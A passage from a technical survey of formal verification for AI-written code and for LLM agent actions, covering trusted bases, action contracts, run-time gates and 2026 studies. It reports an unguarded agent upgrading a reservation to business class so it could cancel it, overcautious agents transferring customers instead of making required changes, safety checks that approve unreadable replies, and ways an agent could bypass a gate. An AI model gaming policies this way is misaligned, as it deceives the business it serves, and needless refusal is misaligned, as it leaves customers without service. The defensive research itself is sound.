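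| Proof kernel or solver | It accepts only valid proofs | Trusted | Trusted |
| Specification | It expresses what people want | Trusted | Trusted |
| Description of the language or processor | Commands really behave as described | Trusted | Trusted |
| Compiler | Machine code does what the source code does | Trusted | Removed |
| Runtime and libraries | Supporting code works as assumed | Trusted, unless verified too | Removed, if part of the binary |
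| Operating system | It answers requests as assumed | Trusted | Trusted |
| Hardware | The processor and memory follow the description | Trusted | Trusted |

Proof kernels are probably the least worrying layer. Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a proof checker, because the checker is a small program that is itself verified. But the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 got past Lean's kernel. Dafny's users have to trust more software than a small proof checker.

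The description of the language or processor causes more trouble. When a language model reads a program and rewrites it in Lean, any proof is about the rewritten version. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep its copies in agreement, Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. That formal model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such specifications from leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the real code.

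Careful testing narrows this gap without closing it. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the standard implementation of Python, into Lean line by line. Each copy had to agree with the real Python on at least 50,000 inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. The proofs led to 418 bug reports, of which about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Yet several statements with valid proofs were false of the real Python. In the copy of the JSON encoder, for example, a request for memory always succeeds, but on a real computer a large enough request fails. Andrews and Zhang caught such errors by also testing every accepted statement against real Python.

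Proofs about machine code need a description of the processor instead. One description serves for every program on that processor, so many people have reason to check it. In a list of what its Lean proofs about the system SP1 depend on, the Ethereum Foundation includes a RISC-V model that a dedicated task group maintains, along with the tool that converts this model into Lean. (RISC-V is an open instruction set with fairly simple instructions.)

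A compiler can turn correct source code into incorrect machine code. zkSecurity describes one way to deal with this, which is to verify the C source and then compile it with CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Anthropic and DeepMind instead proved theorems about the compiler's output. If the compiler makes a mistake that would make a theorem false, the proof fails. These proofs therefore don't rely on the compiler, or on any description of C or Rust, being correct.

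The same applies to libraries and to the runtime, the supporting code that a language adds to every program. The proof covers their instructions if the developer copies them into the binary (static linking), but it does not cover libraries that the operating system loads when the program starts (dynamic linking).

### Which binary do people run?

A theorem about machine code applies only to the binary it was proved for. The Anthropic proofs are about RISC-V binaries that contain musl, a small version of the standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most users run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, a larger C library. The proofs don't cover these users' binaries, but they are good evidence that the source code is free of memory errors, because such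 an error would usually show up in the RISC-V binary too. A bug in the users' compiler or in glibc would not show up there.

Leip's security company, Zellic, is trying to close this gap for x86, and its figures help explain why Anthropic chose an easier target. Before reaching its own first line, a simple C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function in musl has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps, while the glibc version for the processor Zellic chose has 316, including 45 jumps.

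Zellic and its partner V12 proved a theorem in Lean about a complete run of one such x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it. The theorem shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. It doesn't rule out a crash or hang during glibc's startup, but it limits what the run can do before that, such as what it can print.

It still relies on assumptions about the two lowest layers. The processor must be the same model as the one in Zellic's test machine, Linux must not refuse the program's requests for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it while it runs. A debugger, a faulty memory chip or a shortage of memory could each break one of these assumptions.

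### An overflow underneath a verified library

A test of the Lean version of zlib shows that a verified program can still fail because of its runtime. Claude had proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gibibyte returns the original. The kirancodes.me blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program in the spring of 2026. Its author deleted all theorems and documentation from the code so that the attacking agent, also Claude, would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand.

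It found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. When a Lean program needs an array of *n* bytes, a C++ function in the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. The function computes this sum in 64 bits, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wraps around to 23 instead of reaching 2⁶⁴ + 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the caller read data into them as if there were room for *n*.

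In other words, the function has a precondition that nobody had written down:

```
{24 + n < 2⁶⁴}  b := allocate(n)  {b has room for n bytes}
```

A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to violate it. The file contains a field for the size of the compressed data, which an attacker can set to the largest possible number. The library passes this number to the runtime without checking it.

The theorem about compression is still true, because in Lean's logic an array is just a finite sequence, with no memory to reserve and so no such step to go wrong. The C++ function exists only in the running program, so the Ethereum Foundation lists Lean's runtime as trusted only for people who execute a Lean program. The Foundation's own proofs don't require executing one. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to at least 11 April 2026, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

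The agent also found a way to crash the library itself. If the size field is set to several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program tries to reserve that much memory and stops with an error. The `unzip` command avoids this by first comparing the value in that field with the size of the file. The bug was in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved any theorems about that part.

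Researchers were finding bugs in the unverified parts of verified software before AI wrote proofs. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with CSmith, a tool that generates random C programs. According to kirancodes.me, they found no bugs in the verified optimization passes of the CompCert compiler, but they did find some in its front end, which first reads the program and was unverified at the time.

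### Do such bugs count against verification?

Defenders of verification can reply that both cases support them, because the errors were in the parts without proofs, and the parts with proofs withstood more than 100 million attempts to break them. Fixing an error in the trusted base is also unusually worthwhile, since one correction to the C++ function protects every Lean program that runs on the new version. Tolmach and Klaus make the same point about tools that translate programs into logic. Correcting one translation rule repairs every program that uses it, whereas people have to find and fix each mistake in a model's own translation separately. Leip likewise treats the proof checker and the description of the processor as work that people do only once.

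This is convincing for the buffer overflow but not for the crash. The check on archive sizes is missing from one library, and adding it there doesn't protect other libraries. Sharing a layer also means that every program that depends on it may be vulnerable at the same time until a fault in it is fixed.

Users also have trouble telling where the proved part ends. A developer who chooses a library because it is "verified" may never find out which of its functions were verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography, and argued that the vulnerabilities followed a structural pattern. Cryspen responded a week later with an essay on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

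A no-crash theorem about the compiled binary, like Anthropic's, could have exposed both zlib bugs. The binary would have included Lean's runtime, so the proof would have failed at the addition that wraps around. The oversized memory request would have blocked the proof only if the description of the operating system allowed such requests to fail. Zellic's theorem assumes that they succeed, as does the first copy of Python's JSON encoder.

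## How can a specification be attached to an agent's action?

The command in a Hoare triple can be a tool call instead of code. A tool call is an AI agent's request to another program, for example to pay a customer or cancel a flight. The state then consists of facts about the agent's environment, such as how much money a shop has refunded today. An action contract gives the tool a precondition and a postcondition, like the contract of a procedure. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool whose precondition is that the amount is positive and the payment method valid, and whose postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation number.

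With code, the state is the program's own variables. An agent's environment may be a bank, a website or a warehouse, and the contract can only refer to a description of it, called a state model. In *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the state model is a table of names, values and types. Most weaknesses in action contracts come from differences between the state model and the environment.

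### Robots that push boxes

Researchers wrote contracts for actions long before language models existed. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, designed a planning program for a robot that moves between rooms and rearranges objects. The program's state model was a set of logical statements, such as `AT(box, a)` for "the box is at place a" and `ATR(a)` for "the robot is at place a". Each action had a name, a precondition and two lists of effects. For pushing an object `u` from `x` to `y`, they would be:

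```
push(u, x, y)
precondition:  AT(u, x) and ATR(x)
delete:        AT(u, x), ATR(x)
add:           AT(u, y), ATR(y)
```

The delete list contains the statements the action may make false, and the add list contains those it makes true. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the goal. If a useful action's precondition does not yet hold, the planner looks for other actions that would make it hold.

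The two lists addressed the frame problem, which is how to express everything that an action leaves unchanged. Green's earlier system needed a separate axiom for each such fact, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot walks past them. Nilsson and Fikes listed only the facts that change and assumed all others stay the same. The frame rule of separation logic justifies a similar conclusion about memory, but STRIPS had no such guarantee about the room. If the robot knocks over a lamp while pushing the box, the state model still incorrectly lists the lamp as upright.

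### Reasoning about a model that nobody can verify

STRIPS chose its actions by a search that people could inspect. A modern agent's actions come from a language model, and nobody knows how to prove that the model will choose well. But we can prove properties of the system around the model without assuming anything about the model's choices.

The trick is to treat the model's output as an arbitrary value. Verifiers already have a command for this, the `havoc` from Dafny's translation of loops. Leino (2016), in *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*, gives its weakest precondition, which in the notation used here is:

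```
wp(r := any value, Q)  =  for every r, Q
```

For example, if `Q` is `r ≤ 500`, the weakest precondition is "for every `r`, `r ≤ 500`". This is false, so no starting state guarantees `Q`. If `Q` is `r × r ≥ 0` and `r` is an integer, the weakest precondition is true because `Q` holds for every value of `r`. Leino describes the value of `r` as "demonically chosen", meaning that a proof must hold even for the worst possible choice. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a standard format for verification tasks, uses the same interpretation.

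A proof of this kind holds whether the model makes an honest mistake, a customer has tricked it, or it is trying to cause harm. The proof also remains valid when the developer replaces the model. However, it cannot rely on the model to do anything useful, since "any value" includes a request to do nothing.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) treats the language model as an adversary that can send any tool call. The proof's only assumption about the model's connection to the world is that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. An agent that also has a command line and the password to the payment service could bypass that software, and the proof would not apply.

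### A refund agent with a daily limit

Suppose that a shop lets an agent refund customers, but wants it to pay out at most £500 a day. Let `total` be the amount refunded so far today, in whole pounds. The contract for the refund tool is:

```
{total = t and amount > 0 and t + amount ≤ 500}
refund(order, amount)
{total = t + amount}
```

Here `t` is the old value of `total`.

Without further protection, the agent chooses an order and an amount, then calls the tool. To prove that the call meets its precondition, we would have to show that `amount > 0 and total + amount ≤ 500` holds for every `amount`. An amount of 1,000 is a counterexample, so the proof fails, however well the model behaves in tests.

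The remedy is a gate, a piece of ordinary code that checks the precondition and refuses the call if the check fails:

```
order, amount := any values
if amount > 0 and total + amount ≤ 500
then refund(order, amount)
else skip
```

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes the same division of labor, in which the language model only proposes actions and a small program makes the final decision to permit or block them.

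We can now prove that each step preserves the invariant `total ≤ 500`. There are two branches:

- If the test succeeds, the refund's precondition holds because it is the same formula as the test. By the postcondition, the new total is `total + amount`, which the test has just shown to be at most 500.
- If the test fails, the gate does nothing, so `total` is unchanged and still at most 500.

Neither case depends on which order or amount the model chose, so the step satisfies the triple `{total ≤ 500} step {total ≤ 500}` for every proposal. The total is 0 at the start of the day, so by the loop rule the invariant holds before and after every step.

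Here is a run with three proposals:

| Proposal | `total` before | `total + amount` | Gate | `total` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | pays | 200 |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | pays | 450 |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | refuses | 450 |

The agent could still refund £50 that day. At midnight, another command sets `total` to 0, which also preserves the invariant. The agent can therefore refund £500 just before midnight and another £500 just after, which the shop may not have intended when it asked for a daily limit.

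The proof of the invariant would succeed even if the contract and the gate left out `amount > 0`. But then a proposal of −1,000 would pass the gate and, if the tool accepted it, reduce `total` from 0 to −1,000. A refund of £1,500 would pass next, because it brings `total` to 500, the daily limit. The invariant would hold throughout, although the agent had paid a customer three times that limit. As with sorting, the specification needs a second condition that is easy to forget, in this case `amount > 0`.

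### Chaining actions

Agents usually need several actions to finish a task. The rule for a sequence of commands applies to actions too, so what one action establishes must imply what the next one requires.

Suppose the model presents its three refunds as a plan at the start of the day. After the first, the postcondition gives `total = 200`. The second requires `200 + 250 ≤ 500`, which is true, and leaves `total = 450`. The third requires `450 + 100 ≤ 500`, which is false. A verifier would reject the plan before any money had moved, whereas the gate alone would allow the first two payments and then refuse the third. Rejecting the plan in advance is better if all three payments belong to one settlement with one customer.

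Real plans also depend on results that nobody knows beforehand. He and colleagues have the model write its plan as a graph, in which each step makes at most one tool call and conditions determine which step comes next. The result of a call is again an arbitrary value, but this time the verifier may assume that it satisfies the tool's postcondition. At each call, Dafny has to prove:

```
everything known so far and the condition for this branch
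    implies the precondition of the call
```

One example from He and colleagues is a plan for canceling an airline reservation. The plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if the customer booked at most 24 hours ago. The airline also requires a check that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, but the plan omits it. A contract on the cancellation tool's inputs cannot express this rule, because the rule is about what the agent did earlier. He and colleagues therefore add a log of all calls to the state that Dafny reasons about. The rule then becomes an ordinary assertion that every cancellation in the log comes after a check of the same reservation that found no flight had been flown. The faulty plan's log contains a cancellation but no check, so Dafny rejects the plan.

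Koomullil certifies a run step by step by chaining the steps. Each step has a record of the state before and after it, and the state before each step must equal the state after the previous one. This is stricter than requiring one condition to imply the next. If the software rereads the state each time, the chain also breaks whenever someone else changes a recorded fact between two steps.

### Proofs in advance and checks at run time

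Both a proof and a run-time check can use the same contract, but they give different guarantees:

| Method | When | What it covers | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the gate | Once, before anyone uses the agent | Every proposal in every run | The developer repairs the gate |
| Proof about a plan | Before the plan starts | Every result that the tools' contracts allow | The model writes another plan |
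| Precondition check | Before each call | This call | The gate refuses the call |
| Postcondition check | After each call | This call | The action has already happened |

These methods work best together. A language model may depart from its verified plan, so He and colleagues also check each call as the agent makes it. The gate in the refund example is a run-time check, and the proof about it holds for all runs.

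The last row of the table is the difficult case. Liu et al. update their state model only if a tool's result passes the postcondition check, and otherwise discard the result. This is sensible when a search tool returns nonsense, but it could be dangerous for refunds. If the tool pays £200 but returns a garbled confirmation, and the software discards that result, `total` stays at 0 and the gate will allow another £500, for £700 in all. He et al. instead stop the whole run when a postcondition fails, because the failure shows that the contract was wrong and that proofs based on it are no longer reliable.

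### Tools that break their contracts

The proof about the refund agent assumes that the tool does what its contract describes. He et al. list this assumption among the conditions for their proofs. If the shop wrote the tool, it can verify the code against the contract with a verifier such as Dafny. If the tool belongs to a bank, the contract becomes part of the trusted base.

Even a reliable payment service can break the contract if it makes a payment but a network failure stops its reply from arriving. A partial-correctness triple guarantees nothing about a call that does not return, so the gate cannot determine whether the customer was paid. If the gate retries the call, the customer may be paid twice.

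The usual remedy for retries is an idempotency key, a unique label that the gate attaches to each refund. If the service receives the same label twice, it pays only once. The gate can also protect the daily limit by adding the amount to `total` before it calls the tool, and subtracting it again only if the service confirms that it did not pay. The invariant is then `paid ≤ total ≤ 500`, where `paid` is the money that has really left the account. A lost reply may leave `total` too high, and the agent may refuse a refund that it could have made, but it will not exceed the limit. (This still assumes that the service never pays more than the amount requested.)

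When a payment goes wrong, the software can try a compensation, a second action that cancels the effect of the first. *Atomix* (2026) describes idempotency keys and compensations as the mechanisms current agent frameworks rely on. Some actions have no compensation, such as sending an email that somebody has already read.

### State that changes after the check

Suppose the contract also requires that nobody has refunded the order before. The agent looks up order 17 and finds no refund. While the model composes its next request, an employee refunds the order by hand. The agent then refunds it again, because its state model is out of date. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

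In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this problem in 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks for agents. Each task needed at least two tool calls. They read the correct sequence of calls for every task and found that in 56 of them, a later call relied on data that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in the meantime. An attacker or a colleague could change the data between those calls, but the count doesn't show how often anything goes wrong.

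They also tested three remedies, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor, which used GPT-4o to identify risky pairs of tools, detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The third remedy fused two tools into one, so that the model did not have to run between the check and the action. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

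A newer model might do better on the first two remedies, but the third is limited whatever the model, because a busy shop's database can change in the 0.07 seconds between the check and the action. To close that gap, the system that holds the data has to check the precondition and carry out the action as one indivisible step. For example, the gate could send the database a request to refund order 17 only if its record is still at version 8. If an employee has changed the record, it is now at version 9 and the database rejects the request.

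This remedy is not available for every tool, because a shop can add version numbers to its own database but not to other people's websites. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change after the agent has chosen a button and before it clicks, so the click may land on something else.

### Effects that nobody listed

Like the STRIPS operators, the refund contract specifies only what changes and relies on the assumption that everything else stays the same. Suppose the payment service charges the shop £2 for each refund. The theorem about `total` remains true, but `total` leaves out the fees. After the refunds of £200 and £250, `total` is 450, but the shop is £454 poorer. The difference could be large with many small refunds, since 500 refunds of £1 would cost the shop £1,500.

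In Dafny, a method must declare what it may change in a `modifies` clause, and the verifier checks the method's body against that clause. Koomullil suggests a similar approach for agent actions, based on separation logic, in which each contract covers only the resources that the action reads and writes. This works only if the list of resources is complete, and a verifier cannot check the list for an outside service without the service's code.

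Metere's approach limits the kinds of effect an action can have. For agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, a tool analyzes each script without running it and lists every kind of effect the script could have, such as reading files or sending data over the network. If the list contains anything the skill's author did not declare, the skill fails the check. The list may include effects the script can't have, so the check may reject harmless scripts. The analysis would show that a refund script contacts the payment service, but not that the service charges a fee.

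Effects can also come from abandoned plans when an agent tries several plans in parallel and keeps the best one. According to *Atomix*, the plans make real tool calls, so the discarded ones leave their effects behind. *Atomix* proposes deciding separately when an effect may become permanent, instead of treating it as settled as soon as the tool returns.

### Two refunds at once

Now suppose that the shop runs two agents with the same £500 limit, and that `total` is 200. Both propose a refund of £250 at the same moment:

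| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks 200 + 250 ≤ 500 | | 200 |
| 2 | | checks 200 + 250 ≤ 500 | 200 |
| 3 | pays 250 | | 450 |
| 4 | | pays 250 | 700 |

Each gate works correctly on its own, but if both agents compute the new total from the old value of 200, both write 450 and the record shows no violation.

Susan Owicki and David Gries worked out in the 1970s how to detect this kind of error in a proof. For every condition that one process relies on, they check that no action of the other process can make it false. After step 2, agent B relies on `total + 250 ≤ 500`. Agent A's payment raises `total` from 200 to 450, which makes the condition false, so the two proofs interfere and we cannot combine them.

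The simplest repair is a lock that lets only one gate at a time check, pay and update the total. Agent B's check then happens after agent A's payment, and the gate refuses because £450 + £250 is £700, which exceeds the limit. Another repair is to give each agent its own limit of £250. Each agent guarantees that it will stay within its limit and relies on the other to do the same, which logicians call rely-guarantee reasoning. Koomullil proposes it for parallel tool calls. Separate limits need no lock, but an agent that has used up its £250 must refuse a refund even if the other agent has paid nothing.

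Databases have long offered a more general guarantee, called serializability: running several tasks at once gives the same result as running them one after another in some order. *CoAgent* (2026) calls this the ideal property for systems of several agents but finds that the two standard ways of achieving it suit them badly. One locks data while a task uses it, and the other lets tasks run freely and redoes any that conflict. *Position* (2026) attributes the difficulty to speed. A database transaction takes microseconds, while a language model takes seconds or minutes to respond, so locks would keep other agents waiting and redoing tasks would be slow.

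For the refund limit, this difficulty mostly disappears. The proof about the gate holds wherever a proposal came from, so the model can take any amount of time and use outdated information, and the lock only has to cover the check, the payment and the update. A task such as reorganizing a warehouse is harder, because its steps make sense only if the facts behind the whole plan stay true. *CoAgent* suggests letting the language model judge which changes matter to its plan, since some, such as a new line in a log file, usually don't. This saves work, but it makes the guarantee depend on the model's judgment, and the gate was designed to avoid that dependence.

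### Paying the right customer

The shop also wants the agent to pay the right customer the right amount. Part of this is easy to formalize. If the state model contains the price of each order and the account that paid for it, the precondition can require that the refund go to that account and not exceed the price.

He and his colleagues formalize another part for their airline. The amount of a refund must derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, which rules out a number the model made up. But their check establishes only that the amount depends on the result of a lookup, so a refund of twice the ticket price would also pass.

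Other parts have no obvious formula. For example, a customer may be entitled to a refund only if a vase arrived broken, but the database contains nothing about the vase except the customer's complaint. Koomullil tries to verify only that an output meets a stated specification given its inputs, not that claims about the outside world are true.

Even when a rule can be formalized, a language model may formalize it wrongly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports results from one benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a planning language descended from STRIPS. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. He and colleagues let a model draft their contracts and rules, then went through each airline or shop policy clause by clause themselves.

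The usual solution for the broken vase is to ask a person. An employee looks at a photograph and approves the refund, and the gate's precondition includes `approved(order)`. The proof then guarantees that the agent never refunds an order without approval, but not that the employee was right about the vase.

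## Do contracts on agent actions work in practice?

An action contract is worth having if agents would otherwise break it and the gate that enforces it lets legitimate work through. In 2026 several teams measured one or both of these conditions, mostly with agents that fix software, manage files or serve customers.

### Calls that cannot work

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes bugs in Python projects, for calls whose preconditions were false. Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9%) were faulty, meaning they relied on something untrue at that moment, such as the existence of a missing file. Faulty calls occurred in 46.6% of the runs that failed to fix the bug and in 32.3% of those that succeeded. More than 85% of the faulty calls concerned files or names in Python code.

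Such mistakes usually do no damage, because the call fails with an error message, but they waste effort. When the agent recovered, it took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens (the word fragments that models process and users pay for). After 30% of the errors the researchers traced, the agent never retried the call.

Nobody has to write contracts for this kind of mistake, because the precondition can be read from the call itself. For example, the Python line `from dvc import DVC` requires a package called `dvc` that contains the name `DVC`. In one run, the package existed but did not contain `DVC`. StateMirror infers such conditions from the text of a call and checks them against the project before the call runs. If it cannot tell whether a condition holds, it lets the call through.

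On 2,508 actions that experts had labeled, StateMirror caught 1,011 of the 1,401 faulty ones (72%) and raised false alarms on 64 of the 1,107 valid ones (6%). It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action. The best of three language models that judged the same actions caught 53%, raised 330 false alarms and took about 18 seconds.

Shan and colleagues then took 79 runs in which StateMirror had found a faulty call, replayed each up to that call, and let the agent continue with StateMirror blocking such calls. This cut the average time by 15.8% and the tokens by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks both with and without the blocking. The 79 runs came from a set of 475, so the saving over all runs would be about 2% of tokens if the others were of similar length. Qwen3.8, the newer model used in these runs, seems to make fewer such mistakes. StateMirror found a faulty call in 17% of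 Qwen3.8's runs, though it misses some, whereas 44% of the older runs contained one.

Conditions inferred from a call alone determine only whether the call can run. A request to refund £1,000 does not include the shop's daily refund limit of £500, so somebody has to write that condition down.

### Checks that miss the point

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agents call a language model and act on its reply, to see whether the software contains the conditions it needs. In Hoare's terms, the call to the model is the command. The precondition restricts when and with what input the program makes the call, and the postcondition restricts which replies it accepts. The agents run 48% of the models' outputs as code or use them to determine what to do next, and no person sees 73% of those.

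A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed an independent account of what each call requires. One AI agent described the purpose of the call without mentioning how the program implements it. A second agent, which never saw the code, derived the necessary conditions from that description. A third extracted the conditions the code enforces, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed this work and made 17,428 judgments in total.

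In 82% of the places where the programs made a call, they checked something both before and after it. Yet they failed to fully meet 63% of the 2,699 conditions that the calls needed, and only 5.3% of the calls had all their conditions met. A low share is expected because a typical call has about four conditions. If each had an independent 37% chance of being met, only 2% of such calls would meet all four.

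Conditions on replies were unmet most often, at 72%, because programs tend to check a reply's form but not its meaning. The research agent STORM asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. Its code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a refusal in other words, or a lowercase "no", counts as approval. In another agent, an optional safety check approved a tool call whenever the model's reply was empty or unreadable.

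Many programs also rely on the model to meet conditions that no code verifies. These make up 67% of the conditions that the programs impose through the prompt, and some would be easy to check, such as a limit on the number of items in a list.

Only some unmet conditions are dangerous. Weng and colleagues judged 290 of the 1,697 gaps exploitable, and in 114 of these the missing condition contributed to the harm. The 114 gaps came from 60 distinct faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of them in tests. Small code changes that enforced the missing condition stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and closed 23 of the faults completely. When a fault did not trigger, it was usually because the model refused or its provider's safety filter blocked the request, and a different model might not refuse.

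The 63% figure depends on the researchers' judgment of what each call needs, and other analysts would have listed somewhat different needs. The evidence for the repairs doesn't depend on that judgment, because an attack that worked before the change no longer worked afterward.

### A gate for file operations

Koomullil tested a gate of this kind in May 2026, on an agent that used GPT-5 and nine file tools. For each of five tasks, the tools had contracts built from conditions on a file's location, age and owner and on the number of deletions so far. A contract for deleting files might look like this:

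```
{path is in the sandbox and owner = user and
 age > 30 days and deletions = d and d < 5}
delete(path)
{path no longer exists and deletions = d + 1}
```

The sandbox is the part of the file system that the agent may use. Each condition is a Lean predicate that a program can evaluate before the action runs.

Koomullil had planned to hide misleading instructions in the text the agent reads. But GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of them in a preliminary trial, so the gate would have had almost nothing to block. Koomullil therefore inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the runs, as if the model had proposed them. This fairly tests a gate that is supposed to work whatever the model proposes, but it doesn't measure how often a real agent would propose such actions.

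The gate blocked 12 of the 18 (67%). A deny-list, which blocks commands that match forbidden text patterns, blocked 5 (28%), and without any gate all 18 went through. The gate blocked none of the 6 destructive actions that the tasks allowed, but it did block one harmless request for information about a file outside the sandbox.

Koomullil had registered a target of 95% before the experiment, and the gate clearly missed it. Five of the six unsafe actions it allowed came from an attempt to delete six files under a limit of five. The gate allowed five deletions and blocked the sixth, as the contract required, but the registered plan counted all six deletions as unsafe. The other action moved a recently changed file. It didn't break the contract either, because the task's contract for moving files deliberately left out the age condition.

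The gate therefore enforced every condition that it had. Whether the five deletions were also failures depends on whether five was a sensible limit.

The accompanying Lean theorem states that every step in a certified run satisfies its contract. Its proof uses no axioms, but the theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, because a certificate must contain a proof that the precondition and postcondition hold. Koomullil points out that an axiom-free proof doesn't establish that the property is the right one.

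All these numbers come from a very small sample. The 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 89% for the gate and 11% to 50% for the deny-list, so they overlap slightly. The true uncertainty is larger because six of the 18 actions belonged to one sequence and were not independent. Zero refusals out of six is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 46%. Koomullil planned 30 tasks but ran only five to save time and money, and picked the unsafe actions by hand.

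### Checking what comes back

ToolGate (Liu et al., January 2026) uses contracts mainly to help agents finish their tasks. It checks a tool's precondition before each call. If the result fails the postcondition, ToolGate keeps it out of its state model and tries another suitable tool.

In one worked example, a user asks about the weather in New York, and a weather service replies that it is sunny and 72 degrees. This answers the question, but ToolGate rejects it because the postcondition also requires a humidity reading. ToolGate then calls a second service, which returns the same temperature along with the humidity. Here the overly strict postcondition causes only one extra lookup.

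Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 online interfaces, and on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, which connects agents to real services. On MCP-Universe with GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of the tasks, compared with 51.5% for the best competing method. The groups are small. In one group of 33 tasks, ToolGate completed 15 and the best competing method completed 13.

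Removing the contracts had a much larger effect. The average fell to 52.5% without precondition checks, to 46.2% without postcondition checks, and to 37.6% without either. On these tasks, catching bad results evidently mattered more than preventing bad calls.

ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls on MCP-Universe. It stopped 17.6% before they ran, most often because the model had invented a value such as a file identifier, and it rejected the results of another 11.8%, more than half of them for being empty. Nobody counted how many of these rejections were mistakes like the one in the weather example. The rejections do not seem to have slowed the agent down, since the average number of calls per task on ToolBench fell from 6.78 to 4.21.

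The paper's formal derivations prove less than they appear to. The main theorem is that if every contract is sound and the starting state satisfies an invariant, then every run is safe and preserves the invariant. A step is "safe" if, whenever ToolGate accepts a result, the result satisfies the postcondition and ToolGate updates the state accordingly. But ToolGate accepts only results that satisfy the postcondition, so every step is safe by definition. The claim about the invariant is more substantive, but it assumes that each contract preserves the invariant, and Liu and colleagues only sketch the proof.

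One derivation also contains a slip. It equates the test before a call with a formula that requires the tool's result to satisfy the postcondition, which is impossible to check before the call. The program's test checks only the precondition. Even without this slip, the theorem is about ToolGate's state model and does not rule out harmful actions that the contracts permit. The experiments measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

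### A verified plan with a monitor behind it

Soteria (He et al., November 2026) uses Dafny to verify the agent's plan before it runs and a monitor to check each call. Dafny checks the plan against the contracts and the company's policy. It also checks that the plan cannot get stuck, which means that wherever the plan branches, the condition for at least one branch must be true. If a plan fails verification, the model gets up to eight more attempts. If none of them passes, Soteria runs the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look for another way forward in the plan's remaining steps.

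The team tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks. In 50 of them the agent served airline customers, in 114 it served customers of an online shop, and 43 involved files, documents and command lines and came from a benchmark called Toolathlon. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6:

| | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, no guard | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
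| Completed without a violation, no guard | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Completed with Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Cost per task, no guard | $0.32 | $0.37 | $0.97 |
| Cost per task with Soteria | $0.80 | $0.64 | $0.43 |

With Soteria, none of the four models committed a violation. Three other guards, including one that used a language model to judge each call, all let some violations through.

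The monitor blocks any call that would break one of the policy formulas, and He et al. counted violations with the same formulas. Zero violations therefore shows that the monitor works, but not that the formulas capture the policy. They also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results.

One airline task shows how an agent could satisfy the formulas and still violate the policy. Business-class reservations qualify for cancellation, so an agent without a guard upgraded a reservation to business class and then canceled it. The policy does not permit this, but the benchmark gave the agent full marks. Soteria would have blocked that run because the agent never checked whether the customer had already flown. However, the eligibility formula requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class or another valid ground. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked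 it up again and then checked the flights would satisfy both cancellation formulas.

Soteria also raised the completion rate, which is more surprising because a guard can only take options away. In the shop, Opus without a guard was often too cautious. It changed an order in only 57% of the tasks that required a change, and in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human. When it had a plan that named the change to make, it always made one.

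Verifying the plan had little effect on its own. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

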